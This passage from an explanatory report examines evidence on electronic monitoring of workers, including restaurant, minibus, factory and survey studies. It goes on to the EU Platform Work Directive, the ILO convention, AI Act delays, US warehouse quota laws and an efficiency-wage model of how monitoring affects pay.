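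Theft that the program could detect fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by far more, $2,975 a week, or about 7 percent. Either waiters had been stealing much more than the program could detect, or they started selling more. The researchers favour the second explanation. American waiters live largely on tips, so those who can no longer steal can recover some of the lost income by selling more drinks and giving better service. Average tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from 14.8 percent of the bill. This fits the researchers' explanation, because less theft alone would not make customers tip more. But the rise is small, and a drop in undetected theft could still explain part of the extra revenue.

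Most of the change came from existing staff. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but rarely within two weeks of a report, so managers were probably not firing them. Waiters with no such record got 2.25 more hours of work a week. Some workers therefore benefited from monitoring, which is easy to miss in studies of stress and satisfaction.

### Trackers in Kenyan minibuses

Privately owned minibuses called matatus carry most commuters in Nairobi. The owner sets a daily revenue target and pays for repairs, and the driver keeps the fares above the target. A driver who takes a bumpy shortcut around a traffic jam earns more, but the owner pays if an axle breaks.

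Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave a randomly chosen half of the owners an app with the data for six months. The app showed where each minibus went, how long and how far it drove, and any safety violations, but not how much money the driver collected. Drivers in both groups knew about the trackers, so the trial measures what owners did with the information and cannot show how drivers react to carrying a tracker.

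Kenyan minibus owners with the monitoring app lowered their drivers' daily target by about 5 percent, and the drivers took fewer risks with the vehicle. By the fourth month, repair costs had fallen by roughly 45 percent and profits had risen by almost 14 percent, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). These owners also appeared more likely to buy another minibus.

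The drivers earned about as much as before but worked around 10 percent more hours. Before the trial, the average driver took home about $9.60 a day, which is 69 cents an hour over a 14-hour day. The same pay over 15.4 hours is 62 cents an hour. An earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), estimated how much the job as a whole was worth to drivers, accounting for the effort it takes. It estimated that drivers lost $31, or 7 percent of that value, while owners gained $41.

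Yet 98 percent of drivers said at the end that they preferred driving with the device, because owners trusted them more. Before, an honest driver could not prove that he had stayed on his route. The economic model leaves out the value of that trust, so both results could be right. Drivers may also have told researchers what they thought their employers wanted to hear. Schönholzer, one of the researchers, warns that in other settings monitoring could make employees feel less trusted.

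Monitoring may have worked in the restaurants and minibuses because it revealed costly behavior by workers that employers could not see before. An employer that already times every scan in its warehouse has much less to learn from another sensor. The pooled studies mostly test monitoring in general rather than monitoring aimed at a specific problem like these, so their near-zero average is not surprising.

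### When monitoring leads to more rule-breaking

In 2002 Nagin and colleagues published a field experiment at a company whose staff phoned people to ask for donations. Callers earned more for each pledge, so they had a reason to invent some. The company checked pledges by calling people back, and the researchers varied how likely callers thought they were to be caught. Some callers cheated more when the risk was lower, as economists would predict. But a substantial share did not respond to the change in risk, and how callers responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them. As Pierce and colleagues point out, the experiment did not test whether less cheating led to better work.

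Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring can encourage rule-breaking. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, published in 2021, those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. Because employers might simply monitor more where staff misbehave, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 people tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The half who were told this cheated more. The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when people thought they were treated fairly.

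These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because monitoring can reduce the behaviour it targets and increase other kinds. A waiter who steals from the till is likely to be caught by a program designed to detect theft. An office worker whose employer logs her keystrokes can still take a long lunch or do a task badly, and the monitoring gives her more reason to. A study that measures only one kind of behaviour will therefore miss part of monitoring's effect.

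Bernstein's 2012 study of a Chinese mobile phone factory examined visual supervision. Students who took jobs on the production lines noticed that workers had found faster ways to assemble phones but hid them whenever a manager came near, because hiding them was easier than explaining why they were breaking the official procedure. Bernstein then hung curtains around a few randomly chosen lines, and their output rose by 10 to 15 percent, apparently because workers could experiment and help each other without being watched.

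The factory still counted how many phones each line produced, so the curtains hid the workers' methods but not their output. This is hard to do with software that records every movement. The experiment involved only a few lines in one factory, and privacy from a passing manager may not have the same effect as privacy from a scanner. The result also depended on workers having better methods to hide. In other jobs, such as waiting tables, workers might use privacy to hide misconduct instead.

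### Safety on the road

Monitoring one kind of dangerous behaviour can make another more common. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronic monitoring made truck drivers less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours, but more likely to crash. This may be because drivers who can no longer falsify their logs have to cover the same distance in less time. If so, employers would also have to relax delivery schedules to avoid the extra crashes.

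Kenyan owners wanted to protect their vehicles. The longer working days could also have endangered passengers, although *Monitoring in Target Contracts* reports that a companion paper found no significant increase in safety problems. In *Safer Driving for a Price*, Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley (2026) tested incentives for safe driving in a randomised trial of 203 Kenyan minibuses. Speeding fell by 29 percent and harsh braking by 13 percent, with little sign that drivers drove dangerously at other times or in other places instead. The incentives had only modest effects on hours and earnings. But the safety improvements faded quickly, and the researchers think lasting change would need continued enforcement or stronger incentives.

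A device can also warn the worker directly. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves. That is the company's own finding, and firms tend to try new safety equipment after an unusually bad period, when accidents would probably have fallen anyway. Still, a warning to stop clearly benefits a tired driver of a heavy truck, and the device could give that warning without sending anything to a manager.

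### Anxiety, pace and injury in a national survey

The broadest evidence on health in the United States comes from the National Survey of Workplace Technology, which also measured how common monitoring is. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, designed the survey, and the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,273 workers in July 2024. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2024) reports that workers whose employers electronically tracked their productivity all the time were worse off on every measure of health and safety than workers whose employers never did.

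| Reported by workers | Productivity never monitored | Productivity monitored all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Work faster than is healthy or safe | 15% | 46% |
| Feel anxious at work | 41% | 53% |
| Had an injury at work in the past year | 4% | 9% |
| Had an injury that needed medical attention | 2% | 7% |
| Had an injury that required time off | Under 1% | 5% |

The difference in pace is by far the largest. It is also the most direct, since employers often track productivity to increase it. The difference in anxiety is much smaller, and two in five workers whose productivity nobody monitors also feel anxious at work.

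The injury figures are based on only about 90 injured people, or 7 percent of all respondents. If a fifth of respondents were monitored all the time, the 9 percent of that group who had been injured would be about 23 people, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the result.

The survey is also cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered it once, so it shows that monitoring and injuries occur together but not which came first. An employer may install cameras because people keep getting hurt. The survey recorded only what workers believed about the monitoring, and someone who has been injured may pay more attention to it.

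A third possibility is that some jobs are both more dangerous and easier to monitor. Suppose that 12 percent of a company's 1,000 loaders get hurt each year, compared with 2 percent of its 1,000 office workers. Suppose also that the company monitors 800 of the loaders and 200 of the office workers, and that monitoring has no effect on anyone's safety.

| | Loaders | Office workers | Injured | Injury rate |
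|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 800 | 200 | 96 + 4 = 100 | 10% |
| Not monitored | 200 | 800 | 24 + 16 = 40 | 4% |

The monitored workers get hurt two and a half times as often as unmonitored workers, although the monitoring causes no injuries. This misleading difference disappears if one compares monitored and unmonitored workers who do the same job, whether loading or office work.

After Hertel-Fernandez made this kind of statistical adjustment for the characteristics of workers and their workplaces, the injury rates were 5.2 percent for people who were never monitored and 9.6 percent for those monitored all the time, so most of the gap remained. This makes it less likely that the type of job explains the whole gap. But the adjustment covers only characteristics the survey recorded. Two workers with the same occupation in the same industry may still lift very different weights, and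 a company that pushes its staff hard may both monitor them more and maintain its equipment badly. Hertel-Fernandez describes the evidence of a causal link as suggestive.

Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used the monitoring for discipline, 57 percent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Monitoring that workers associated with safety or with improving their performance was not related to pace or injuries. The call-centre surveys similarly linked punitive uses to more stress. But people who have been warned for slowness are more likely to think the system exists to punish them, so the answers about purpose may partly reflect how hard the employer already pushes.

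Among unionised workers, 85 percent reported monitoring, compared with 64 percent of other workers. Unionised workers were also much more likely to say that it protected their health and safety. Unions may negotiate better uses of the technology, but they are also more common in industries where safety monitoring makes obvious sense, such as transport.

Researchers could learn more about the effects of monitoring by following workers before and after their employer introduces it, and comparing them with similar workers whose employer has not yet done so. Such studies are still rare, and König's review calls for more of them. *The Invisible Eye?*, an older example, followed call-centre employees over time and found better call quality when electronic assessments were closer together. This does not prove that the assessments improved the calls, since a supervisor may have chosen whom to assess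 more often.

### Old tools and human decisions

Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, well before language models could grade phone calls. Most took place in call centres or laboratories, often with students, and the average participant was 29. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. There is little research on older workers, professions such as nursing, or how monitoring changes the behaviour of managers, who may themselves lose freedom when they have to meet targets on a dashboard.

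In most of this research, people also made the decisions. A restaurant manager read the weekly report and decided what to do about a waiter, and a minibus owner decided whether to change the target. Managers seem to have fired very few waiters. A program that automatically fired everyone it flagged might have deterred more theft, but it might also have removed waiters who would otherwise have stopped stealing and sold more drinks. The study of an AI assistant for customer-support agents involved a language model, but it tested advice that agents could ignore.

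The American survey is more relevant because it also asked about automatically assigned tasks. Among people who always received tasks automatically, 47 percent said they worked too fast and 10 percent had been injured, compared with 15 percent and 5 percent of people who never did. However, "automatic" could mean anything from a simple rota program to a system that learns how much work each person can handle.

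An employer could test the effect of automated decisions by collecting the same data at every site, then letting software issue warnings at a randomly chosen half of the sites and having supervisors decide whether to issue them at the rest. Companies that introduce such software one site at a time, as the restaurant chains did, could run this comparison at little extra cost.

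## Laws on algorithmic management and their delays

The most detailed law on algorithmic management is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024. It allows only humans to close platform workers' accounts and bars platforms from processing some kinds of data about workers. But a directive takes effect through national laws, and only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Employees outside platform work must wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's main protections. In the United States, several states regulate warehouse quotas, but California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025.

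### The Platform Work Directive

The directive covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Under its best-known rule, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, a court must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of the rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed, so a rider can use them without first winning a dispute about employment status.

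By a worker's first day, the platform must explain in writing what it monitors and why, and which decisions its software makes or supports. It must disclose the main factors in those decisions, how much each one matters, and the grounds on which it may close an account or refuse payment. It must update the worker before any change that affects working conditions. Under these rules, Deliveroo would have had to tell its Italian riders how much reliability counted compared with participation, though probably not the exact formula. Workers can take their ratings to another platform, but the directive does not require the new platform to consider them.

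Platforms may not use automated systems to:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process private conversations, including those with colleagues or union representatives
- collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or striking
- infer traits such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion, health or union membership
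- identify a worker by searching a database of biometric data

The first of these bans goes further than the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, which covers only inferences from biometric data such as the voice. Under the first ban, a platform also could not use a language model to search a courier's messages for signs of anger. The last ban still seems to let platforms compare a selfie with a photo the same worker supplied earlier, a common way to catch people who rent out their accounts.

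Platforms must also inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one if the cost is proportionate. These rules do not give unions a veto. Every two years, the platform has to evaluate how the system's individual decisions affect workers, with their representatives involved. It must also give workers a private, unmonitored way to contact one another, which could help scattered riders to organise.

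The directive gives self-employed workers less protection. Their representatives can see the platform's information and request reviews, but have no right to consultation. The directive's ban on using software to put "undue pressure" on people or endanger their health protects only employees.

### How the rules apply to one closed account

Jana is an imaginary self-employed courier in Bratislava, Slovakia, one of the four countries that met the deadline. On Monday 11 January 2027, the platform's software flags her for fraud because she marked six deliveries as complete 300 metres from the customers' addresses. The addresses are in a new housing estate that the platform's map puts in the wrong place.

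The software can't suspend or close Jana's account by itself. Peter, an employee, looks at the alert and closes the account the same day. The platform must give her written reasons by the time the closure takes effect, and name a contact person she can discuss the facts with. That person needs the training and authority to do this properly, so a chatbot that repeats the word "fraud" would not meet the requirement.

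Jana asks for a review on 20 January. The platform has two weeks, until 3 February, to send a precise written answer. But if the closure infringed her rights, the platform has to correct it within two weeks of the original decision, by 25 January, nine days before the answer is due. National laws could remove this oddity, for instance by requiring a quicker answer. The platform also has to prevent similar mistakes, which here means fixing the map, and Jana can seek compensation for the work she lost.

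Her case would be different if the software had used forbidden data. It is allowed to use her location during deliveries, but not on her day off. It is also not allowed to read her private messages to other couriers, even if she admitted in them that she was cheating. This will sometimes protect a dishonest worker, but a platform that could search messages for fraud could also find out who was planning a strike.

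If Jana sues, the court can order the platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential information about its software. A union can support her, or request the review for her if national law allows it. If the platform later drops her and she presents facts suggesting it was retaliating against her for using these rights, it must prove it had another reason.

The weakest point is Peter's part in the decision. The directive requires a "human being" to close the account but does not specify how long that person must spend on the case or what information they need. Staff who oversee and evaluate the system must have competence, training and the power to override the software, but the directive does not expressly extend this requirement to whoever closes accounts. Peter could approve 200 closures in a four-hour morning, or one every 72 seconds. A court could still find that no human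 had meaningfully made these decisions, as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber's reviews. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The directive also makes no exception for emergencies, such as a report of a drunk driver, so platforms need someone on duty at night to suspend accounts. A large company can afford night staff, but a small one might find this difficult.

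### Why most countries missed the deadline

All but four EU countries missed the deadline, and unions warned that some governments planned to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), an article on the news site EUobserver. Haász (2026), citing EUobserver, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Two days earlier, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted only three, leaving out Lithuania. Haász notes that some late countries already have part of the rules in place. Malta and Cyprus, for example, have laws that give platform workers employment status.

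Of the 27 EU member states, 23 (85 percent) missed the deadline for this directive, a much higher share than usual. Between 2012 and 2023, member states missed 29 percent of such deadlines (5,902 of 20,076), according to *Zero for 27* (2026), on the personal blog Thoughts of European.

The reasons for the delays vary by country. French law presumes that registered platform workers are independent, so France has to undo a system it created. Its labour minister said in September that parliament was unlikely to pass a bill before the session ends in February 2027, ahead of the presidential election in April. Portugal's new rules were part of a wider labour reform that parliament rejected in June. Czechia's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, only a month late.

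Germany had not published a draft law by the start of December. Food-delivery platforms there often use intermediaries to employ their riders, and the government has to decide what to do about this subcontracting. Unions want to ban it, as Germany did in the meat industry, and the platforms are lobbying against a ban. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, called for a bill and suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) also says that a ban would help. The directive allows intermediaries but requires countries to give their workers the same protection as workers hired directly. That may be hard to enforce when a platform directs riders through its app but a small subcontractor employs them.

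A country can also meet the deadline, or narrowly miss it, with a weak law. Finland's July 2026 draft includes a presumption of employment, but only for proceedings by public authorities, so it would not bind platforms directly. Two union confederations on the working group that prepared the draft formally dissented, according to Demokraatti's *Wolttikuskien oikeusturvaa parantava laki lausunnoille* (2026).

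The delay matters because workers generally can't use a directive against a private company until it becomes national law. If Jana lived in Paris, she could not rely on the directive's deadlines or its ban on processing certain data in a lawsuit against her platform. French judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they could not rewrite a statute that contradicts it. She could sue the French state for damages, which might take years. She would still have her rights under the GDPR, including Article 22 if no human took part in the closure.

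The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delaying a law to protect whistleblowers, as Simet and Bacciarelli note. It also fined Spain €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day (about €7.2 million a year) over rules on work-life balance. These sums are small for a national budget, and none of the money goes to the workers who went without protection. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

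### The first global treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain abstained. Employers' representatives and a few governments had argued for more flexible rules.

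The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them. They can also ask for a review if the platform withholds pay or closes their account, and the platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in the process.

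These rights are weaker than those in the EU directive. The convention lets software close Jana's account and involves a human only if she asks, whereas the directive requires a human from the start. The convention bans unreasonable delay but sets no deadline like the directive's two weeks. It covers decisions "generated" by a system, so a platform could argue that the software only advised Peter. That argument is much harder to make under the directive, which covers decisions that software "supports". Governments that ratify the convention must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and they may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise.

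The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force twelve months after two countries have ratified it, which means June 2027 at the earliest. Negotiators also ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a legal analysis, acknowledges significant compromises but credits the convention with fully recognizing that platform work is work. The convention's main practical benefit may come in countries that have no comparable rules. If Kenya ratified and implemented it, a driver in Nairobi whose suspensions keep getting longer, like the one Human Rights Watch interviewed, could demand an explanation and a review.

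### The AI Act and ordinary workplaces

The platform rules do not cover warehouse pickers or call-centre agents, even if almost identical software manages them. The EU law that could help them most is the AI Act, which classes many uses of AI at work as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, decide on promotions or dismissals, assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance.

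The Act divides the duties between the developer and the employer. The developer must assess the system's risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the developer's instructions, appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it. A worker who is badly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask what role the AI played and what the main reasons for the decision were.

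The Act's duties on developers could do the most to help a call-centre agent whose accent the software misunderstands. A developer that tested its speech model on different accents might find the problem before any employer bought the product. But the Act does not limit how fast an employer may expect people to work or require a human to decide on a dismissal. It also covers only AI, so it would probably not apply to a simple rule such as Amazon's warnings to the slowest 5 percent of pickers.

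These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The amendment did not postpone the duty to explain individual decisions. But that duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define them, so workers probably cannot demand explanations under the Act before December 2027 either.

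Some systems will escape the duties for longer. If a developer sells one copy of a product before the new date, it can keep selling that product without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that launches a program for scoring employees in November 2027 could therefore still sell it unchanged in 2029. Most AI products change often, so few may keep the exemption for long. However, a vendor that redesigns a biased scoring model may have to comply with the whole Act, which it could avoid by leaving the bias in place.

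The main European and international rules compare as follows for a worker who faces dismissal or the closure of an account:

| Law | Workers covered | When it applies to a decision | Main protection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers | Software takes or supports it | A human must decide; explanation and review | National laws on time in four countries |
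| ILO convention | Platform workers | Software generates it | Explanation and review on request | Not before June 2027, and only where ratified |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Everyone | Software takes it alone | Human intervention and a right to contest it | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Everyone | High-risk AI influences it | Human oversight of the system; explanation | From 2 December 2027 |

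Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that the ILO convention could serve as a model for conventional workplaces. Workers need an explanation when software threatens their livelihood, whether or not they work for a platform. The article also warns against copying every platform rule. That is sensible, because an office worker may already have a manager to talk to, a works council and a formal dismissal procedure, while a courier may have only an app. These protections help less if the manager can see only a score and doesn't know how the software produced it.

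### The European Parliament's request

The European Parliament's employment committee tried to close this gap in November 2025, when it adopted a report calling for a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Like the Platform Work Directive, its proposal would have banned employers from inferring sensitive facts such as racial origin or health, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management*.

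The full Parliament passed a resolution on algorithmic management on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Parliament asked the Commission to assess the likely impact of new rules and then present a proposal, according to the resolution's summary, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (European Parliament, 2025). *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that members had removed an explicit call for legislation after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. The vote showed broad support for doing something about algorithmic management but left it unclear whether Parliament wanted binding rules.

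Only the Commission can propose EU laws, but it must answer such requests within three months. It discussed the resolution on 10 March 2026 and replied that it welcomed the aim of transparent, fair and safe systems. It took note of the request for a proposal but did not promise one, and added that the EU should also encourage employers to adopt AI. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak", according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. Bertuzzi had predicted that the ambiguous resolution would not end the Commission's internal disagreement over whether to include algorithmic management in its planned Quality Jobs Act.

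### Warehouse quota laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the Platform Work Directive, but some states regulate work rates directly, which the European laws hardly do. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since January 2022, was the first such state law. It covers companies with at least 100 employees in one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. They must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible consequences of missing it.

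California also bans quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the time to walk there) or following safety rules. A worker who thinks a quota has done this can request their own work-speed data for the past 90 days. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

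New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since June 2023, is similar but also lets workers request combined speed data for colleagues who do the same job. A worker warned for slowness can use this data to check whether most colleagues also miss the target, in which case the target is probably unrealistic. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed their own versions. Minnesota's definition of a quota also includes standards that separate time spent on tasks from time not spent on them, so it can cover rules on idle time.

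Amazon's rankings are a difficult case for these laws. In June 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined the company $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, about $100 each. The commissioner found that Amazon had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers, and it appealed. An employer that ranks its workers can't write down in advance how many items someone must process to stay out of the slowest 5 percent, because that depends on how fast everyone else works that week. A law could solve this by banning discipline based on rank, or by requiring employers to announce a minimum rate that is always enough to avoid discipline.

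The quota laws could reduce injuries by giving workers time for safe movements and proper breaks, but disclosure alone may not slow anyone down, because an employer can comply by giving workers a written copy of the same demanding target as before. To measure the effect, researchers could use the injury records that warehouses file with the federal safety regulator, comparing the change in injury rates at large Californian warehouses after 2022 with the change at similar ones in states without a quota law. Comparing California before and after the law would not be enough, because Amazon's injury rate fell across the country during those years.

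### California's "No Robo Bosses" bill

In 2025, California's legislature tried to regulate employers beyond warehouses with Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", by Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill would have required employers to tell workers about software used for decisions on matters such as pay, schedules and discipline. Employers could not have relied solely on such software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they relied on it mainly, a human reviewer would have had to consider other information too, such as a supervisor's evaluation. This review requirement would have gone further than the Platform Work Directive's.

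Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He agreed that such software could harm workers but considered the bill too broad, because it would have required even businesses with harmless tools to send notices. He also pointed to new state privacy regulations that addressed some of the same issues. McNerney introduced a revised version, Senate Bill 947, in early 2026.

The privacy regulations separately give many Californian workers some of the bill's protections. From January 2027, businesses that use software to replace human judgment in important employment decisions must notify the people affected, explain how the software works and, in some cases, let them opt out. A business can avoid these duties by involving a human who understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This is a clearer test than the directive's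 "human being", and Peter would fail it if he only clicked on alerts. But a business that meets the test is exempt from these duties even if the software still strongly influences the decision.

### What employers object to

Employers often complain, as Newsom did, that these laws are too broad. They also object to the cost, overlapping duties and vague wording. Before the December 2025 vote, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, urged the European Parliament in its statement *Algorithmic Management Workplace* to reject the committee's report.

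The cost of human review depends heavily on which decisions the law covers. If a platform with 40,000 riders closes 400 accounts a month, and an employee on €30 an hour spends half an hour reviewing each closure, the reviews cost €6,000 a month, or 15 cents per rider. If the platform also suspends 4,000 riders a month for a few hours each, and reviews these cases as carefully, the total rises to €66,000, or €1.65 per rider. Most platforms could still afford this, and unnecessary suspensions also cost riders money. Having a person review every price or trip would be far too expensive, but the directive does not require it. Small employers have a better case about fixed costs such as documentation and legal advice, which don't shrink much with the number of workers. The directive's preamble includes a request that governments avoid unnecessary burdens on small firms.

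The objection about duplication is partly right. A platform that uses AI to rate couriers may have to comply with the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and, from December 2027, the AI Act. The duties can also be hard to reconcile. The AI Act requires employers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, while the French ruling on Amazon held that 31 days was too long to keep a full set of indicators on each worker. Data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act on this point, and an employer could keep a record of how the model performed without keeping a record of every worker's pauses. But working out how to do this takes legal advice. Regulators could help by accepting one assessment for all three laws. The overlap doesn't justify abandoning the rules, because each one covers cases that the others miss.

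It is unclear from the directive exactly when pressure on a courier becomes "undue", and from the AI Act when a redesign is significant enough to end a product's exemption, so a company can act in good faith and still be fined. But a precise rule is often easier to avoid. A law that banned targets above 300 items an hour would not protect a picker who has to lift heavy boxes at 250, and employers could replace the target with a ranking. Regulators can make a broad rule more predictable by publishing worked examples, as the Commission did for the ban on emotion recognition.

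## How these systems shift power between employers and workers

An employer has power over workers to the extent that it can set terms they cannot change or afford to refuse. Monitoring can add to this power by giving the employer information that workers lack. According to Adams-Prassl, this strengthens managers' position in negotiations over pay, tasks and working conditions. If a union asks for a lower target, for example, the employer can reply that 90 percent of staff already meet it. The union may suspect that many of them do so by skipping breaks, but only the employer has the records to check.

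### The cases compared

| Case | Who sees the data | Who can change the rule | Contesting a decision | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's American warehouses | Managers see everyone's scans; workers see part of their own record | Amazon, within state quota laws | Workers can explain a gap to a manager | Amazon runs most of the large warehouses |
| Call centres | Supervisors see all scores; agents see what the employer shares | The employer, sometimes with a union | Works if a reviewer listens to the recording | Other call centres may use similar software |
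| Uber in Britain | Uber sees both fare and pay; drivers see their own pay | Uber | Very hard for pay, easier for a closed account | Drivers can log off at any time, but their ratings may count for nothing elsewhere |
| Deliveroo in Italy until 2020 | Deliveroo saw everything; riders did not know the formula | Deliveroo | Riders got corrections only for some crashes and accidents | Riders could switch apps but lost their priority |

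In all four cases, the employer had more information than the workers and wrote the rule. Workers' options for responding varied more. An Uber driver can stop work mid-afternoon, which would get a warehouse picker into trouble, but the picker has a manager to argue with. The TUC, Britain's main union federation, says drivers' incomes result from processes they "cannot see, influence or meaningfully challenge".

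Workers find it hardest to contest a platform's treatment of them when they cannot point to a single decision. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of freelancers who gradually stop receiving invitations from clients. Clients may want something else, demand may have fallen, the freelancer may have changed their profile, or the platform may have moved them down its search results. In each case, the freelancer sees only the drop in invitations. To tell these causes apart, a reviewer would need dated records of the freelancer's ranking and of the work available at the time.

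Platform workers have more room to get around the software than workers in conventional workplaces. Riso and colleagues note that these workers can fake their location, reject orders strategically or pass shifts to one another informally, while managers in conventional workplaces are more likely to notice and punish such tricks. But the tricks work only until the company discovers them, and they give workers no say over the rules.

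A worker's freedom to leave depends as much on their finances as on the app. The same software gives Uber much more power over a driver with no other income than over one who can afford to ignore a bad offer. Economists have a simple model that explains why.

### How closer monitoring can lower wages

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, assumed that employers cannot watch workers all the time and that the worst they can do to a slacker is to fire them. If a fired worker could find an equally good job the next day, this threat would mean nothing. Employers therefore have to pay enough to make the job worth keeping. The lowest wage that prevents slacking is:

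w = z + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

- w is the wage.
- z is a worker's income when unemployed.
- e is the cost of effort to the worker, in the same units as the wage.
- q is the rate at which the employer catches a worker who slacks.
- a is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs.
- b is the rate at which people lose jobs for reasons other than slacking.
- r is the discount rate, which measures how much people prefer income now to income later.

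A worker who slacks saves e a year until the employer catches them, which takes 1/q years on average, so the expected saving is e/q. Slacking is worthwhile unless having the job is worth at least that much more to the worker than being unemployed. Acemoglu's lecture *Efficiency Wages* (2024) gives this difference in value as (w − e − z)/(a + b + r). Setting it equal to e/q gives the formula.

Suppose z is $10 an hour, e is $4 an hour, and a, b and r add up to 1.6 a year. If the employer takes a year on average to catch a slacker, q is 1 and the wage has to be 10 + 4 + (4/1) × 1.6 = $20.40. If new software cuts this to about six and a half weeks, q is 8 and the required wage falls to 10 + 4 + (4/8) × 1.6 = $14.80. Workers put in the same effort as before, but the employer saves $5.60 an hour because it no longer has to make dismissal so costly. A wage of $14 would just make up for the effort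 and the lost unemployment income, so a worker on $14.80 has very little to lose by leaving.

The example holds the job-finding rate fixed, but it changes in the full model. Lower wages lead firms to hire more people, which makes new jobs easier to find and weakens the threat of dismissal. Suppose b and r are 0.1 each and a is 1.4, which gives an unemployment rate of 6.7 percent. If unemployment fell to 4 percent, a would rise to 2.4 and the necessary wage to $15.30. Monitoring in this model lowers pay but creates jobs, so some unemployed people gain from it.

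Employers may monitor workers more than is good for the economy as a whole. In one version of their model, Shapiro and Stiglitz find that a tax on monitoring would increase overall welfare. Firms would spend less on supervision, and slightly higher unemployment would discourage slacking instead. This argument for the tax does not depend on any harm to workers' privacy.

### False accusations, resentment and unions

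In the basic model, employers never fire an honest worker for slacking, but software does make such mistakes. Suppose it wrongly dismisses honest workers at a rate of 0.4 a year, or about a third of them annually. This has the same effect as a higher b, because people have less reason to work hard to keep a job they may lose anyway. The necessary wage rises by $1.60 when q is 1, but by only 20 cents when q is 8. Wages would therefore give an employer with very effective monitoring little reason to prevent even a large number of false accusations.

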